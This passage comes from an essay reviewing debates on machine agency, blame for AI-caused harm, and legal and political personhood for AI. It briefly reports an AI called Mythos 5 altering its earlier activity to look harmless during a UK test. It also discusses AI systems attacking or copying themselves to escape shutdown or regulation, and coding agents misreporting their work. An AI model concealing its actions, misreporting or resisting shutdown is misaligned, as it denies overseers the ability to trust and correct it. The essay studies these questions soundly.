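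If the aim is only to compensate victims, the law has an easier method called *strict liability*, which makes a defendant pay regardless of fault. It often applies to people who keep dangerous animals. If a tiger escapes and mauls someone, the owner has to pay, and the court doesn't need to decide whether the tiger is an agent.

Refusing to treat machines as agents can also do harm, as the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish showed in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

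Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. Early accounts blamed them heavily, although the panel's designers had made this mistake very easy.

A definition that reserves agency for humans doesn't force us to blame whichever human was closest to an accident. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island criticised the operators' training and the control room's design without treating the stuck valve as an agent. But if people start by asking which human did it, they will often think first of the person at the controls.

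*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence of how people reassign blame when they can no longer assign it to a machine. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four cases. In one case, scammers cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and used it to fake a kidnapping. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it. Then the researchers told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

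In the first round, 36% of the jurors blamed the AI. Once the AI was removed, some of its share of the blame often went to the victim or the user. The researchers call this "blame leakage" and found it in 27% to 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on how they measured it. If machines merely distracted people from the companies behind them, all of that blame should have gone to the company.

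Even a small shift of blame from an AI to a victim can be expensive for the victim. Suppose she loses $100,000 and the jury moves one percentage point of fault from the AI to her. Under *comparative negligence*, she recovers $1,000 less. Some American courts instead follow *contributory negligence*, under which a victim who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing.

This evidence is limited, partly because the researchers deliberately wrote cases in which the victim had been careless, so jurors could shift blame onto the victim. No comparison group divided the fault a second time without hearing about the AI's legal status, so some jurors may have changed their minds for other reasons. The experiment also changed the AI's legal status, not whether jurors thought of it as an agent. It is still closer to a test of a definition than the studies that varied only wording or behaviour, because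 the researchers told jurors which kinds of thing could be at fault.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI should be liable for all the compensation the victim is owed, not just their own share of the fault. They don't propose letting juries blame AI systems. Their rule would protect victims from some of the consequences when a jury divides fault badly, and lawmakers could adopt it whatever they think about machine agency.

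### Do people come to seem less human?

Critics also fear that we will narrow our idea of a human agent to fit machines. If "agent" means something that registers its surroundings and pursues a goal, they worry that we will start to see people as nothing more than that.

A shared definition of agency doesn't logically imply that humans can only do what machines can. Humans and oxen are animals in the same sense, and no biologist infers that humans can only do what oxen can. But people don't always reason so strictly. Calling someone an animal is usually an insult, even though every person is one. So we need to know how people react when machines start to resemble them.

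In a series of experiments reported in "AI-Induced Dehumanization" (2025), Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill found that when a machine appeared to have social and emotional abilities, people attributed a more humanlike mind to it. They then saw actual people as less human and became more accepting of poor treatment of workers. Kim and McGill call this *assimilation*, because people's view of humans moves towards their view of the machine. When the machine's abilities were too unlike a person's, people tended to contrast humans with it instead.

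Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin report a more reassuring result in "The AI Effect" (2023). They first sorted human attributes into those people thought AI shared, such as using logic and remembering things, and those people thought it lacked, such as love, morality and a sense of humour. People who read about advances in AI rated the attributes it was thought to lack as more essential to being human than people who had not read about them did.

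Both findings could be right, because Santoro and Monin asked what makes us human in general, while Kim and McGill looked at how people regard and treat particular groups of humans. A manager could sincerely say that love and morality make us human and still treat the warehouse staff like equipment.

Kim and McGill varied what machines seemed able to do, and Santoro and Monin varied whether people read about progress in AI, so neither study tested a definition. Still, their results suggest that the choice of shared definition would matter. List and Pettit's definition leaves out emotions, the feature that produced assimilation in Kim and McGill's experiments. But a company can suggest that a chatbot has emotions without defining agency, by advertising it as a caring friend.

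Researchers could test directly for either harm fairly easily by teaching one group a shared definition of agency and another group a definition that covers only humans. Both groups would read the same accounts of an accident involving an AI and of an employee's complaint about working conditions. If the groups blamed the same people and took the employee equally seriously, critics would have to base their argument on what machines do and how companies sell them.

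### Suspecting that nobody is there

People may also treat one another worse because they can't tell who is human. Facal reports that at the Montreal symposium, the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel called this risk *agentic distrust*, the tendency to suspect that whoever we are talking to is not a genuine agent.

Morin-Martel started from a distinction in P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). We usually take a *participant stance* towards other people. We expect them to explain themselves and apologise, and we resent them if they wrong us. We can also take an *objective stance*, treating someone as a thing to manage, work around or ignore. Now that language models can converse fluently and persuasively, we may take the objective stance towards a stranger online because we assume she is a machine. If she is human, we have failed to treat her as someone we owe an answer to.

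A customer might insult the person on a support chat, or stop replying halfway through, because he thinks he is talking to software. Morin-Martel presents this as a moral risk, but the report of the talk includes no measurements of how common it is.

Customers are rude to the support worker because they think she isn't an agent, and they would have less reason to be rude if they thought machines were agents too, so it would be odd to blame a shared definition for their behavior. Agentic distrust depends partly on people still seeing an important difference between humans and machines. Most of us do see one, and for good reason, since a chatbot that says sorry may not be sorry. A clear label on every automated account would help the support worker more than broadening or narrowing the definition of "agent", as long as customers believed that anyone without the label was human.

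## Political agency and legal personhood for machines

Political agency is moral agency plus the capacity to help make collective decisions, contest them and answer for them to others. It is distinct from the right to vote. British women could not vote in parliamentary elections before 1918, but the suffragettes exercised political agency when they organised, protested and defended themselves in court. Conversely, a government could give a machine a vote or an office without making it any better able to defend a decision.

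### Acting among equals

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt distinguished political action from labour, which keeps us alive, and work, which makes lasting things such as tables. We *act* when we begin something new among other people, who may join in, object or ignore us. Founding a trade union is action in this sense because it requires other people, whereas a carpenter can make a table alone.

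Arendt thought that this kind of politics takes place among equals. In *On Revolution* (1963), she pointed out that the ancient Greeks saw citizens as political equals by law rather than by nature, however much they differed in strength or talent. On this view, a machine's unusual abilities would not rule it out as a political agent. A bigger obstacle is that its developer can retrain it if it votes the wrong way, whereas even a courtier who depends on the king's favour can keep his private opinions. Arendt's account therefore leaves open the possibility that machines could be political agents, but it suggests that people would first have to give up a great deal of control over them.

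Arendt also observed that one person begins an action but others have to carry it through. The political theorist Sharon Krause's essay *Agency* applies this to everyday life. When she goes to the lectern on the first day of class, she begins the course only because her students respond as if she has. Other people's responses can also ruin an action. As a student, Krause raised funds door to door with a young black man who could not simply hurry through a rich white suburb, as a white colleague could. When he arrived late for his lift one day and the manager told him he could at least have run to the car, he replied that people there would have thought he had stolen a television.

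Even if other people's responses help to make someone an agent, treating a program as a participant isn't enough to make it one on Krause's account. Krause also requires agents to be accountable, because political theorists need a concept of agency partly to identify which sources of harm we can hold to account. Hurricane Katrina caused great misery in New Orleans, but nobody holds the hurricane to account, because it can't respond to ideas of justice or to other people's claims. Krause accepts Bennett's point that we act only with the help of air, soil and chairs, but doesn't consider them accountable for what people do.

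By this standard, an AI agent is a better candidate than a hurricane, since it can change its plan when someone objects. It is much less clear that the agent can answer for what it has done. When challenged in the UK test, Mythos 5 altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Human officials also cover things up, but a democracy can question them again, publish what they hid and remove them from office, which gives them a reason to be honest.

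### A party to politics or a result of it

Dai contrasts two views of agency that imply different roles for AI in politics. On the *mechanistic* view, an agent takes in information and acts on it, as in List and Pettit's definition. Dai argues that this view turns ethics into a matter of knowledge. If a model answers a moral dilemma badly, its developers will assume it needs more data, and their ideal will be a simulator of a perfectly ethical person. But people who disagree about how to share out public housing may have the same facts and want different things, so they can't use more data to decide whose wishes should prevail.

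On the *volitional* view, an agent actively makes decisions in accordance with its own desires. Dai takes this view from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who distinguished between finding out which of two desires is stronger and judging whether a desire is worthy. Someone choosing between a holiday in the south or the north may only need to know which she would enjoy more. Someone who decides not to act on a spiteful desire because she thinks spite is unworthy is judging what kind of person to be.

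Dai concludes that AI is not an agent on the volitional view, and that we should see it as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting goals struggle over what to build. Suppose a city uses a model to rank applicants for public housing. Officials chose what the model should count as need, a company chose the data, and tenants' groups may have contested both choices. On Dai's view, we should ask whether that process was legitimate and whether its results are correct. Asking this leads us to people who can change the ranking, whereas asking whether the model is ethical may not.

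This is good advice about how to investigate a housing model, but something can be both the outcome of a political process and a party to one. Politicians appoint judges, and they argued over the curriculum that most citizens studied at school. Dai's conclusion that AI isn't a party therefore depends on the claim that it lacks desires it can evaluate, which is disputed in the same ways as other claims about what machines want.

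### Speaking for things that can't speak

Latour would have said that beings can belong in politics even if they can't argue for themselves. In *Politics of Nature* (2004), he pointed out that most people are themselves represented in parliament by others, and that scientists speak similarly for microbes, rivers and the climate. In each case, we can ask whether the spokesperson is faithful. Latour proposed a "parliament of things" that would include spokespersons for both humans and nonhumans. In 2015 he helped to stage a mock climate conference at a theatre near Paris, where students formed delegations for the ocean, the forests and the soil as well as for countries.

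This arrangement makes it harder for the other delegates to agree to dump waste in the ocean, because someone has the job of objecting on its behalf. But the ocean has no way to dismiss a delegate who betrays its interests. Latour might reply that things do resist bad representation, as the scallops did when they stopped anchoring. But people still have to notice the resistance and decide what to do about it. The ocean has representation without political agency, as a baby does when a court appoints someone to protect its interests.

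Representation by spokespersons would work less well for AI systems than for natural entities such as oceans. Unlike an ocean, a chatbot can produce a moving but misleading speech about its needs, and its developer can influence the content. If the developer also supplied the chatbot's spokesperson, the company would have two representatives in the debate, one of them presented as the chatbot's.

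### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister for public procurement, which covers the government's contracts with private companies. He promised that this would rid public tenders of corruption. Pérez (2026) recounts in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that Diella had begun as a chatbot, which Albania's National Agency for Information Society created using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

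Rama decided to create the post, and the president's decree on the new government made him legally responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, write cautiously that the government "claimed to have appointed" an AI agent. Diella addressed parliament on a screen, but giving a speech is only a small part of a minister's job. A minister must also face hostile questions, and can resign or go to prison. If a losing bidder asked why it had lost, Diella might generate an explanation, but officials would have to defend the criteria and correct any mistake.

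ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* adds that the inquiry also concerns suspected cooperation with a criminal group. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. Rama has kept defending the project, and told the United Nations in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

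The investigation into the agency shows a weakness in the argument that an AI minister can't be corrupted. The people who write a program's instructions or choose its data can take bribes, even though the program can't. The investigation isn't evidence that Diella rigged a tender or that Rama appointed it as a cover.

The case also gives little support to the fear that a shared definition of agency would put machines in power. Leibo and colleagues suggest that Diella appealed to people because they think human officials have relationships and interests that might compromise them, while AI has none. On this account, her appeal rested on a supposed difference between machines and people. That difference also makes Diella a poor political agent in Arendt's sense, because a minister with no stake in the country's future has nothing of her own to defend in an argument about it.

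### Electronic persons and state bans

Being a legal person means having rights and duties under the law, which is different from holding an office. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people harmed by robots. It proposed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, and suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

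More than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields called legal personality for robots "inappropriate whatever the legal status model" in a 2018 open letter. They considered three models. Robots with the same legal status as humans would have a claim to human rights such as dignity and citizenship. Robots with the status of companies would need humans to represent and direct them, and robots modelled on a legal trust would need a human trustee.

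The first objection is weak, because a legislature can grant a status that carries some rights and not others. The other two are stronger, because if a robot needs a human to act for it in court, someone still has to find a responsible human. In 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that no AI system has yet received legal personhood.

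Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for machines in advance. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* describes Idaho's 2022 law as the first of its kind. The law also denies personhood to nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, with Utah's list extending to weather and plants. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, count at least four states with such bans.

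The legislative history of the bans on AI personhood in Idaho and Utah suggests that supporters thought only humans should be legal persons, and that extending the status further would dilute human rights. But both states still let companies own property and sue. Their lawmakers evidently accept nonhuman persons when they find them useful, so the bans are better understood as a decision about AI than as part of a general theory of personhood.

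### How a company can be a person without a conscience

The idea that a legal person needn't be a moral agent is much older than AI. Around 1250, Pope Innocent IV described a monastery or similar body as a *persona ficta*, a fictional person. It could hold certain rights, but the Church could not excommunicate it because it had no soul.

Fourie offers a modern version of this distinction. Moral agency concerns an agent's inner motives, while legal agency is the capacity to create rights and duties through one's actions. Legal agency in turn requires more than legal personhood. A newborn baby can inherit a house, and so is a legal person, but she can't sign a contract to sell it. Fourie sorts possible agents by whether they are legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human, and judges how widely scholars accept each combination:

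| Possible agent | Example | Legal agency | Moral agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual human | A competent adult | Conventional | Conventional |
| Group of humans | The joint authors of a libel, or a nation blamed for atrocities | Contested | Contested |
| Non-human collective | A company | Conventional | Contested |
| Non-human individual | An animal or an AI system | Controversial | Controversial |

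A company's legal and moral status can be judged differently because the legal requirements are so minimal. When an authorised manager signs a lease, the company owes rent, and the landlord doesn't need to show that the company intended, in any philosophical sense, to rent the building. French and Velasquez could therefore agree about what the company owes under the lease while disagreeing about whether a company can have a guilty conscience.

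By the same reasoning, companies set a weaker precedent for machines than people often suppose. A company's legal status is no evidence that a machine could be a moral agent, and a machine's lack of a conscience isn't enough to rule out legal status for it. Fourie thinks legal agency may be worth considering for highly capable systems whose persistent behaviour no one can trace to a particular human decision. Legal agency would add to the responsibility of developers and owners, not replace it.

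Fourie's typology can't be used to decide whether to take that step, because it records how accepted each kind of agency is, and acceptance can be mistaken. It also classes an AI system as an individual, though one model may run as thousands of copies with the same weights. A court would have to decide which of those copies had signed a contract before holding the system to it.

### Companies with nobody inside

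Hoel and Aguirre oppose legal personhood for AI by either of two routes. They call the first *natural* personhood, which humans have because of what we are. They argue that it requires a unified conscious experience that lasts over time and includes strong feelings, good and bad. They think current AI systems are probably not conscious, and that any consciousness they do have is not the right kind, particularly when many copies work together like a swarm.

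The other route is *juristic* personhood, which legislatures grant to companies for convenience. This route may pose the more immediate danger. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that a draft Delaware bill allowing AI agents to manage companies has passed a legislative subcommittee. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a new category of non-human corporation in June 2026. A ban on AI personhood like Idaho's would do little to stop such companies, since each would be an ordinary company run by software.

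Hoel and Aguirre call these businesses "machine corporations". Their main worry is that nobody in one could go to prison. Suppose that breaking a safety rule would earn a company $1 million, with a one in ten chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is only $500,000, so a company that seeks only profit will break the rule. A human manager making the same decision might also go to prison, as an engineer and a manager at Volkswagen did.

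Machine corporations could also multiply. In one of Hoel and Aguirre's scenarios, thousands of them register in the Marshall Islands and trade in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files lawsuits, moves the money to sister companies and sets up new companies. Human fraudsters already do this with shell companies, but they need people to sign the forms and keep quiet.

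Legal personhood could also bring political influence. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* distinguishes the "thin" personhood of companies and rivers, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from the "thick" personhood of citizens, which includes the vote. The distinction is blurry, because American companies can spend money to influence elections. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, points out that an AI in charge of a company could do the same. It would then help shape collective decisions without having to answer to anyone for them, which is close to the opposite of political agency. Hoel adds that if AI systems gained the vote, they could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters.

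Hoel and Aguirre propose that no company should operate without a named person who really controls it and answers for its conduct. They admit that they don't yet know how to stop people from selling their names for this purpose.

### Limited standing for practical reasons

Leibo and colleagues start from cases in which the responsible human can't be found. For example, an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers might keep running after its owner dies and cause harm years later. The rule that Hoel and Aguirre favour would make the system illegal, but it wouldn't compensate the victim.

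A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind several companies, so maritime courts can let a claimant sue the ship itself. If nobody defends the ship, the court can sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an ownerless AI system's money or shut down its software.

One proposal treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can take apart. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person to recognise that the local Māori people regard it as an ancestor. Guardians speak for the river, much as Latour wanted spokespeople to represent nonhumans. It has protections even though it can't commit a crime. A ship can be a defendant without deserving protection, and an AI system could likewise have what the proposal calls "sanctionability without suffrage", meaning that courts could penalise it but it could not vote.

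The ship is a good precedent for compensation, but an AI system, unlike a ship, could copy itself and continue under a new name. Leibo and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest compulsory registration, perhaps with a deposit that each system would forfeit if it broke the rules. Hoel and Aguirre also want a register, but with every AI agent tied to a human supervisor. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what should happen when no supervisor can be found.

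Money set aside for victims may not cover their losses either. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises an economic objection by Claudio Zucca, who points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. If the law required each one to hold $10,000, an owner could divide a business among a thousand of them, and someone who lost $500,000 because of one would recover at most $10,000. Zucca adds that many entities may run on the same model, so a single defect could make them all cause harm at once, while the model's developer would pay for only a small fraction of the damage.

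In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) defend legal standing for a different reason. They expect future AI systems to pursue goals that people don't share. If the law gives such a system no rights, and people may switch it off at any time, it has little to lose by attacking first. People who foresee this have a reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems basic rights to own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides can gain more from trade than from conflict.

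Whether trade deters an AI system from attacking people depends on how much it would gain by attacking. Suppose trade is worth 10 units a year to the system, and an attack would bring it 60 units once but end the trade. If it values every year equally, it does better by trading if it expects the trade to last more than six years. If an attack would bring 1,000 units, the trade would have to last more than a century. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that still need people and can't be sure of winning, and weakest for the most powerful systems, which people fear most.

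Hoel replies to such proposals that rights are freedom from control, so granting them to AI means giving up control of it. Alexander and Simon (2026) disagree in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, arguing that even if some future AI were a natural person with a right to go on existing, US law could still require an off-switch that suspended it and saved its state, with regular reviews of whether to restart it. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. Human rights have similar limits, since a government can quarantine someone who has a dangerous infection but has done nothing wrong. But quarantine works because the patient is in one place, whereas a system that had already copied itself could keep operating elsewhere during legal proceedings over the first copy.

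### Who needs a shared definition?

Salib and Goldstein's argument assumes that AI systems can anticipate what people will do and will choose whatever serves the systems' own goals. This is close to List and Pettit's definition of an agent, and it treats humans and machines as players in the same game. But someone who denies that machines have real goals could still accept the whole argument, because a system that behaves as if it wants to keep its property will respond to the threat of losing it.

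Leibo and colleagues set aside whether a system truly has goals and ask whether it is useful to treat it as having them. This approach works for compensation, which requires only the machine's money. It works less well for deterrence, because a penalty deters only a system that takes it into account. Lawmakers would still need to find out how AI systems respond to penalties, even if they never decided which systems to call agents.

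Hoel and Aguirre don't need to deny that machines are agents. Their argument about natural personhood depends on consciousness, and so mostly on whether an AI system is the right kind of moral patient. A machine could meet every condition for agency that humans meet and still fail their test for natural personhood. Their argument about machine corporations depends on copying, prison and money. They expect AI systems to argue for their own rights and use each right they gain to get more, which makes these systems sound at least as purposeful as those that worry Salib and Goldstein.

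Other writers base their case on what machines are. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if we see AI systems as natural agents, we must give them corresponding rights, including the right to modify themselves and to be free from interference they haven't agreed to. It compares companies that own AI systems to slave-owners, whose property claims were no argument against the personhood of the people they enslaved. The paper is right that ownership doesn't disprove personhood, but this doesn't show that agency is enough for rights. A cat is an agent on many accounts, yet its owner may take it to the vet without its consent. Before concluding from an AI system's agency that it has a right not to be retrained, we would need to know how retraining affects its interests, if it has any.

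In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue that machines are not the kind of thing to which anyone could grant or deny rights. As a claim about legal rights, this is hard to reconcile with the legal personhood of New Zealand's Whanganui River. It is more plausible as a claim about moral rights, but that would leave legislatures free to decide whether a legal status for machines would do more good than harm. They also think the best legal comparison for robot rights is corporate rights, which they regard as a warning because those rights have often strengthened businesses at the expense of workers, consumers and voters.

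## Several kinds of agency, or degrees of one

Few of the disputes over legal rights and machine-run companies depended on whether AI systems are agents. Several writers think that anyone who asks that question should say which kind of agency they mean, or how much of it.

According to Facal, Jeff Sebo proposed three levels at the Montreal symposium:

- **Minimal agency:** the agent pursues goals, interacts with its environment and can adapt by itself.
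- **Intentional agency:** it also has beliefs, desires and intentions.
- **Rational agency:** it can also reflect on its beliefs and desires and revise them in the light of reasons.

Plausibly, a bacterium has minimal agency, a cat has intentional agency, and most adults have rational agency. Sebo thinks moral status and responsibility depend more on the two higher levels.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which Sebo co-wrote, uses slightly different levels and links each to a moral question. Intentional agents may have welfare, meaning things can go well or badly for them. Reflective agents have desires about their own desires, and some philosophers think free will and personal identity depend on these. Rational agents can make social contracts, and some theories trace moral, legal and political rights to such contracts, so on those theories political agency belongs at the top level.

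The link between intentional agency and welfare is contested. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) cites Fanciullo, who disputes that the leading theories of welfare apply to current AI agents, and Veit, who argues that only beings that can feel have welfare.

Levels also work badly for anything that has a higher capacity without a lower one. A chatbot can discuss whether its stated preferences are reasonable and revise them when a user objects, but it does nothing until someone writes to it. Separate scales can record that it seems to have part of rational agency, or a good imitation of it, while lacking part of minimal agency.

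### Profiles instead of levels

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agents on five scales. *Goal-directedness* is the tendency to seek out some states and avoid others. *Autonomy* is the ability to start acting without a prompt and, at higher levels, to rely more on learning than on what a designer built in. *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without anyone's help. *Planning* requires having learned that some things are worth getting because they lead to others. *Intentionality* is acting for reasons. Dung thinks a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

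An agent must at least pursue a goal. A robot that moved at random might change its surroundings without help, but it would not be an agent because it would not be trying to achieve anything.

Researchers can test for some of these properties. For example, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. If the rat presses less, even before it gets any more of the food, it was apparently pressing because of what it expected to get. If it presses as often as before, it was probably acting out of habit. An engineer could run a similar test on a program.

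On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. Many pairs of systems can't be ranked this way. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, scores lower than a cat on efficacy but higher on intentionality, so neither has more agency overall.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) profile AI systems for the people who oversee them. They rate each system's autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks it can handle) from 0 to 5, without requiring it to have anything like human beliefs or desires. A Waymo driverless taxi scores 4 on everything except generality, which is 2 because it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, scores 2 for autonomy and efficacy and 3 for goal complexity and generality.

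Each score has different implications for oversight. A system with little autonomy may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need constant monitoring and a way to override it. Complex goals make it harder to check that a system is doing what people wanted. General systems can cause problems in several industries at once, so rules for one industry may not be enough. The scores apply to a system as deployed, because giving the same model new tools can change them.

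Their efficacy scale combines how much a system can change with where it acts, which may be in a simulation, through human intermediaries or on physical objects. Perplexity's Assistant fits none of these categories when it buys soap, because it places the order itself on a live website and doesn't handle physical objects.

Other lists of attributes differ too. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) measures "agenticness" by the complexity of a system's goals and environment, its adaptability and its autonomy. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which reviews 21 works, found that a single author had recently coined the attribute "temporal coherence", although others had discussed memory in different words.

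Some of the differences go beyond wording. A system that never reflected on its reasons could get full marks on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's list but not on Dung's. This difference is acceptable if the lists serve different purposes. An official deciding whether to require an emergency stop doesn't need to know whether a system acts for reasons, but someone deciding whether to blame it does.

### Seven capacities and five agents

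The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton apply one list to living things, organisations and machines. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, treat each agent as a point in a space with seven dimensions:

1. **Representation:** detecting and representing its surroundings, its own state and what it could do.
2. **Goal-directedness:** having or acquiring goals and devoting resources to them.
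3. **Expectation:** estimating how valuable the results of each option would be.
4. **Decision-making:** selecting an option and starting to act on it.
5. **Planning and self-monitoring:** carrying out a series of actions over time.
6. **Learning:** noticing when results differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
7. **Autonomy:** doing all this more or less without outside control.

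Even a sponge larva, which lacks a proper nervous system, has some of these capacities, since it swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle. A grain of sand might follow the same path, but only because the current carried it.

Chai and Railton discuss examples like those below but do not score them, so the ratings are only illustrative. The vacuum cleaner here learns a map of the room and switches itself on when it detects dust.

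| Capacity | Robot vacuum | Coding agent | Company | Child of four | Adult | Moral question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Low: maps a room and its dust | High: reads code, messages and test results | High: keeps more records than any employee could know | Medium: knows her home and family well | High: can consider distant people and places | Could it have known about the harm? |
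| Goal-directedness | Low: has one goal, from its maker | Medium: pursues many goals, mostly from its user | High: sets and changes its own targets | Medium: has strong wants that soon change | High: adopts and gives up lifelong aims | Whose purposes did the act serve? |
| Expectation | Low: compares a few routes at most | Medium: predicts what a change to the code will do | High: forecasts costs and sales | Low: foresees mainly immediate results | High: can foresee effects years ahead | Did it take an unreasonable risk? |
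| Decision-making | Low: starts, stops or turns | High: picks its own edits and commands | High: has procedures for choosing | Medium: chooses, but often on impulse | High: can weigh options and hold back | Did it choose the harmful act? |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Low: works its way around the floor | Medium: finishes long tasks but may misreport them | High: budgets and audits for years ahead | Low: plans a game but not a week | High: saves for retirement | Can it keep a promise? |
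| Learning | Low: updates its map | Medium: learns from failed tests but may not remember them | Medium: changes its rules but loses experienced staff | High: learns fast from almost everything | High: learns from experience and argument | Would criticism change what it does? |
| Autonomy | Medium: cleans unattended but does nothing else | Medium: works alone until its user steps in | High: runs itself within the law | Low: adults supervise and overrule her | High: runs her own life within the law | Who else should answer for the act? |

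On these ratings, the coding agent and the company score at least as high as the child on every capacity except learning. Yet anyone would rescue the child from a fire before saving the software or the company's files. The seven capacities are therefore a poor guide to which beings matter morally.

They don't settle who deserves blame either. We excuse a four-year-old for much we would blame an adult for, partly because she is still learning to see things from other people's point of view and to control herself. Chai and Railton include such abilities, along with emotion and self-reflection, in a further list for more sophisticated agents. Some of these abilities begin early. From the age of three or four, children in a range of cultures resist adults' requests that they see as harmful or unfair.

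Chai and Railton nevertheless think we could hold AI agents accountable much as we hold companies accountable, even though companies have no unified mind or moral emotions. A penalty such as less access to resources would set back an AI agent's goals. The agent could learn from this, but only if it remembered the penalty or its developers used the penalty in training. For the near future, they expect responsibility to lie with the producer or the user.

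### Leaving the concept aside

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) argued that philosophers should stop looking for the conditions of moral agency and instead ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume it, such as holding someone responsible.

One of their reasons was that people in the debate use "moral agent" to mean different things, and have added to the confusion with new terms such as "quasi-responsibility" and "surrogate agency". They also thought that agreeing on a definition might change little in practice. Someone who believes that moral agents must be conscious still has to judge whether other people are conscious from what they say and do. If a machine showed all the same signs, that person would seem to have the same grounds for treating it as a moral agent.

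This second reason is weaker for language models. When a person says she feels guilty, her guilt is usually the best explanation of her words, but when a language model says so, another good explanation is that it learned from a vast amount of text by people who felt guilty.

The proposal still works well in many practical cases. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database. Its user can decide how far to *trust* it by looking at its record, and perhaps let it edit test files but not live data. Deciding how to *control* it means asking who can withdraw its access, and how quickly. As for *blame*, the company might require the agent to explain what happened, while holding the engineer who gave it access responsible. None of this requires deciding whether the software is a moral agent, and the company can include the software in one practice while leaving it out of another.

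However, some questions about blame lead back to the conditions for moral agency. Behdadi and Munthe themselves ask whether we should hold infants responsible if doing so would benefit society. Most of us would say no, because infants don't understand what they are doing. List and Pettit also include understanding as one of their conditions for responsibility. Even if we drop the term "moral agent", we still need to know what the infant or the machine is capable of.

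They also identify a *demarcation problem*. Any test strict enough to exclude machines from a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and any test loose enough to include all those people may admit machines that don't belong. A court could avoid this by applying separate rules to humans and machines, but it would then have to justify the difference on grounds other than the test.

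### Does a scale avoid the original worry?

Suchman objected to a definition on which humans and machines have the same kind of agency. Describing agents by profiles doesn't remove such a definition. Dung counts anything with minimal goal-directedness as an agent, and then describes how agents differ. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny the vacuum cleaner "some title to being an agent". Even on Sebo's account, which divides agency into levels, a person and a much simpler system would both have the lowest level, minimal agency, in the same sense.

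Aristotle noticed a similar difficulty in *On the Soul*, where plants, animals and people have souls with successively more powers. He thought a single definition could cover all these souls, as one definition of "figure" covers triangles and squares, but would leave out what is distinctive about each. A shared definition of agency may likewise be true but not very informative. Profiles supply the missing information and make it easier to ask which differences matter in a given case, as Suchman came to recommend.

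Qualifiers such as "of intermediate autonomy" help only if people use them, and ordinary speech tends to drop them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention that Salesforce, a software company, aimed to deploy "one billion agents" by the end of 2025, a slogan with no reference to how autonomous the agents would be. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale adapts one for self-driving cars. Engineers already had a scale that distinguished full automation from driver assistance, yet Tesla for years sold a system called "Full Self-Driving" that needed a driver's constant supervision. However, experiments on wording have found only small and inconsistent effects on blame, so a missing qualifier may do less harm than critics fear.

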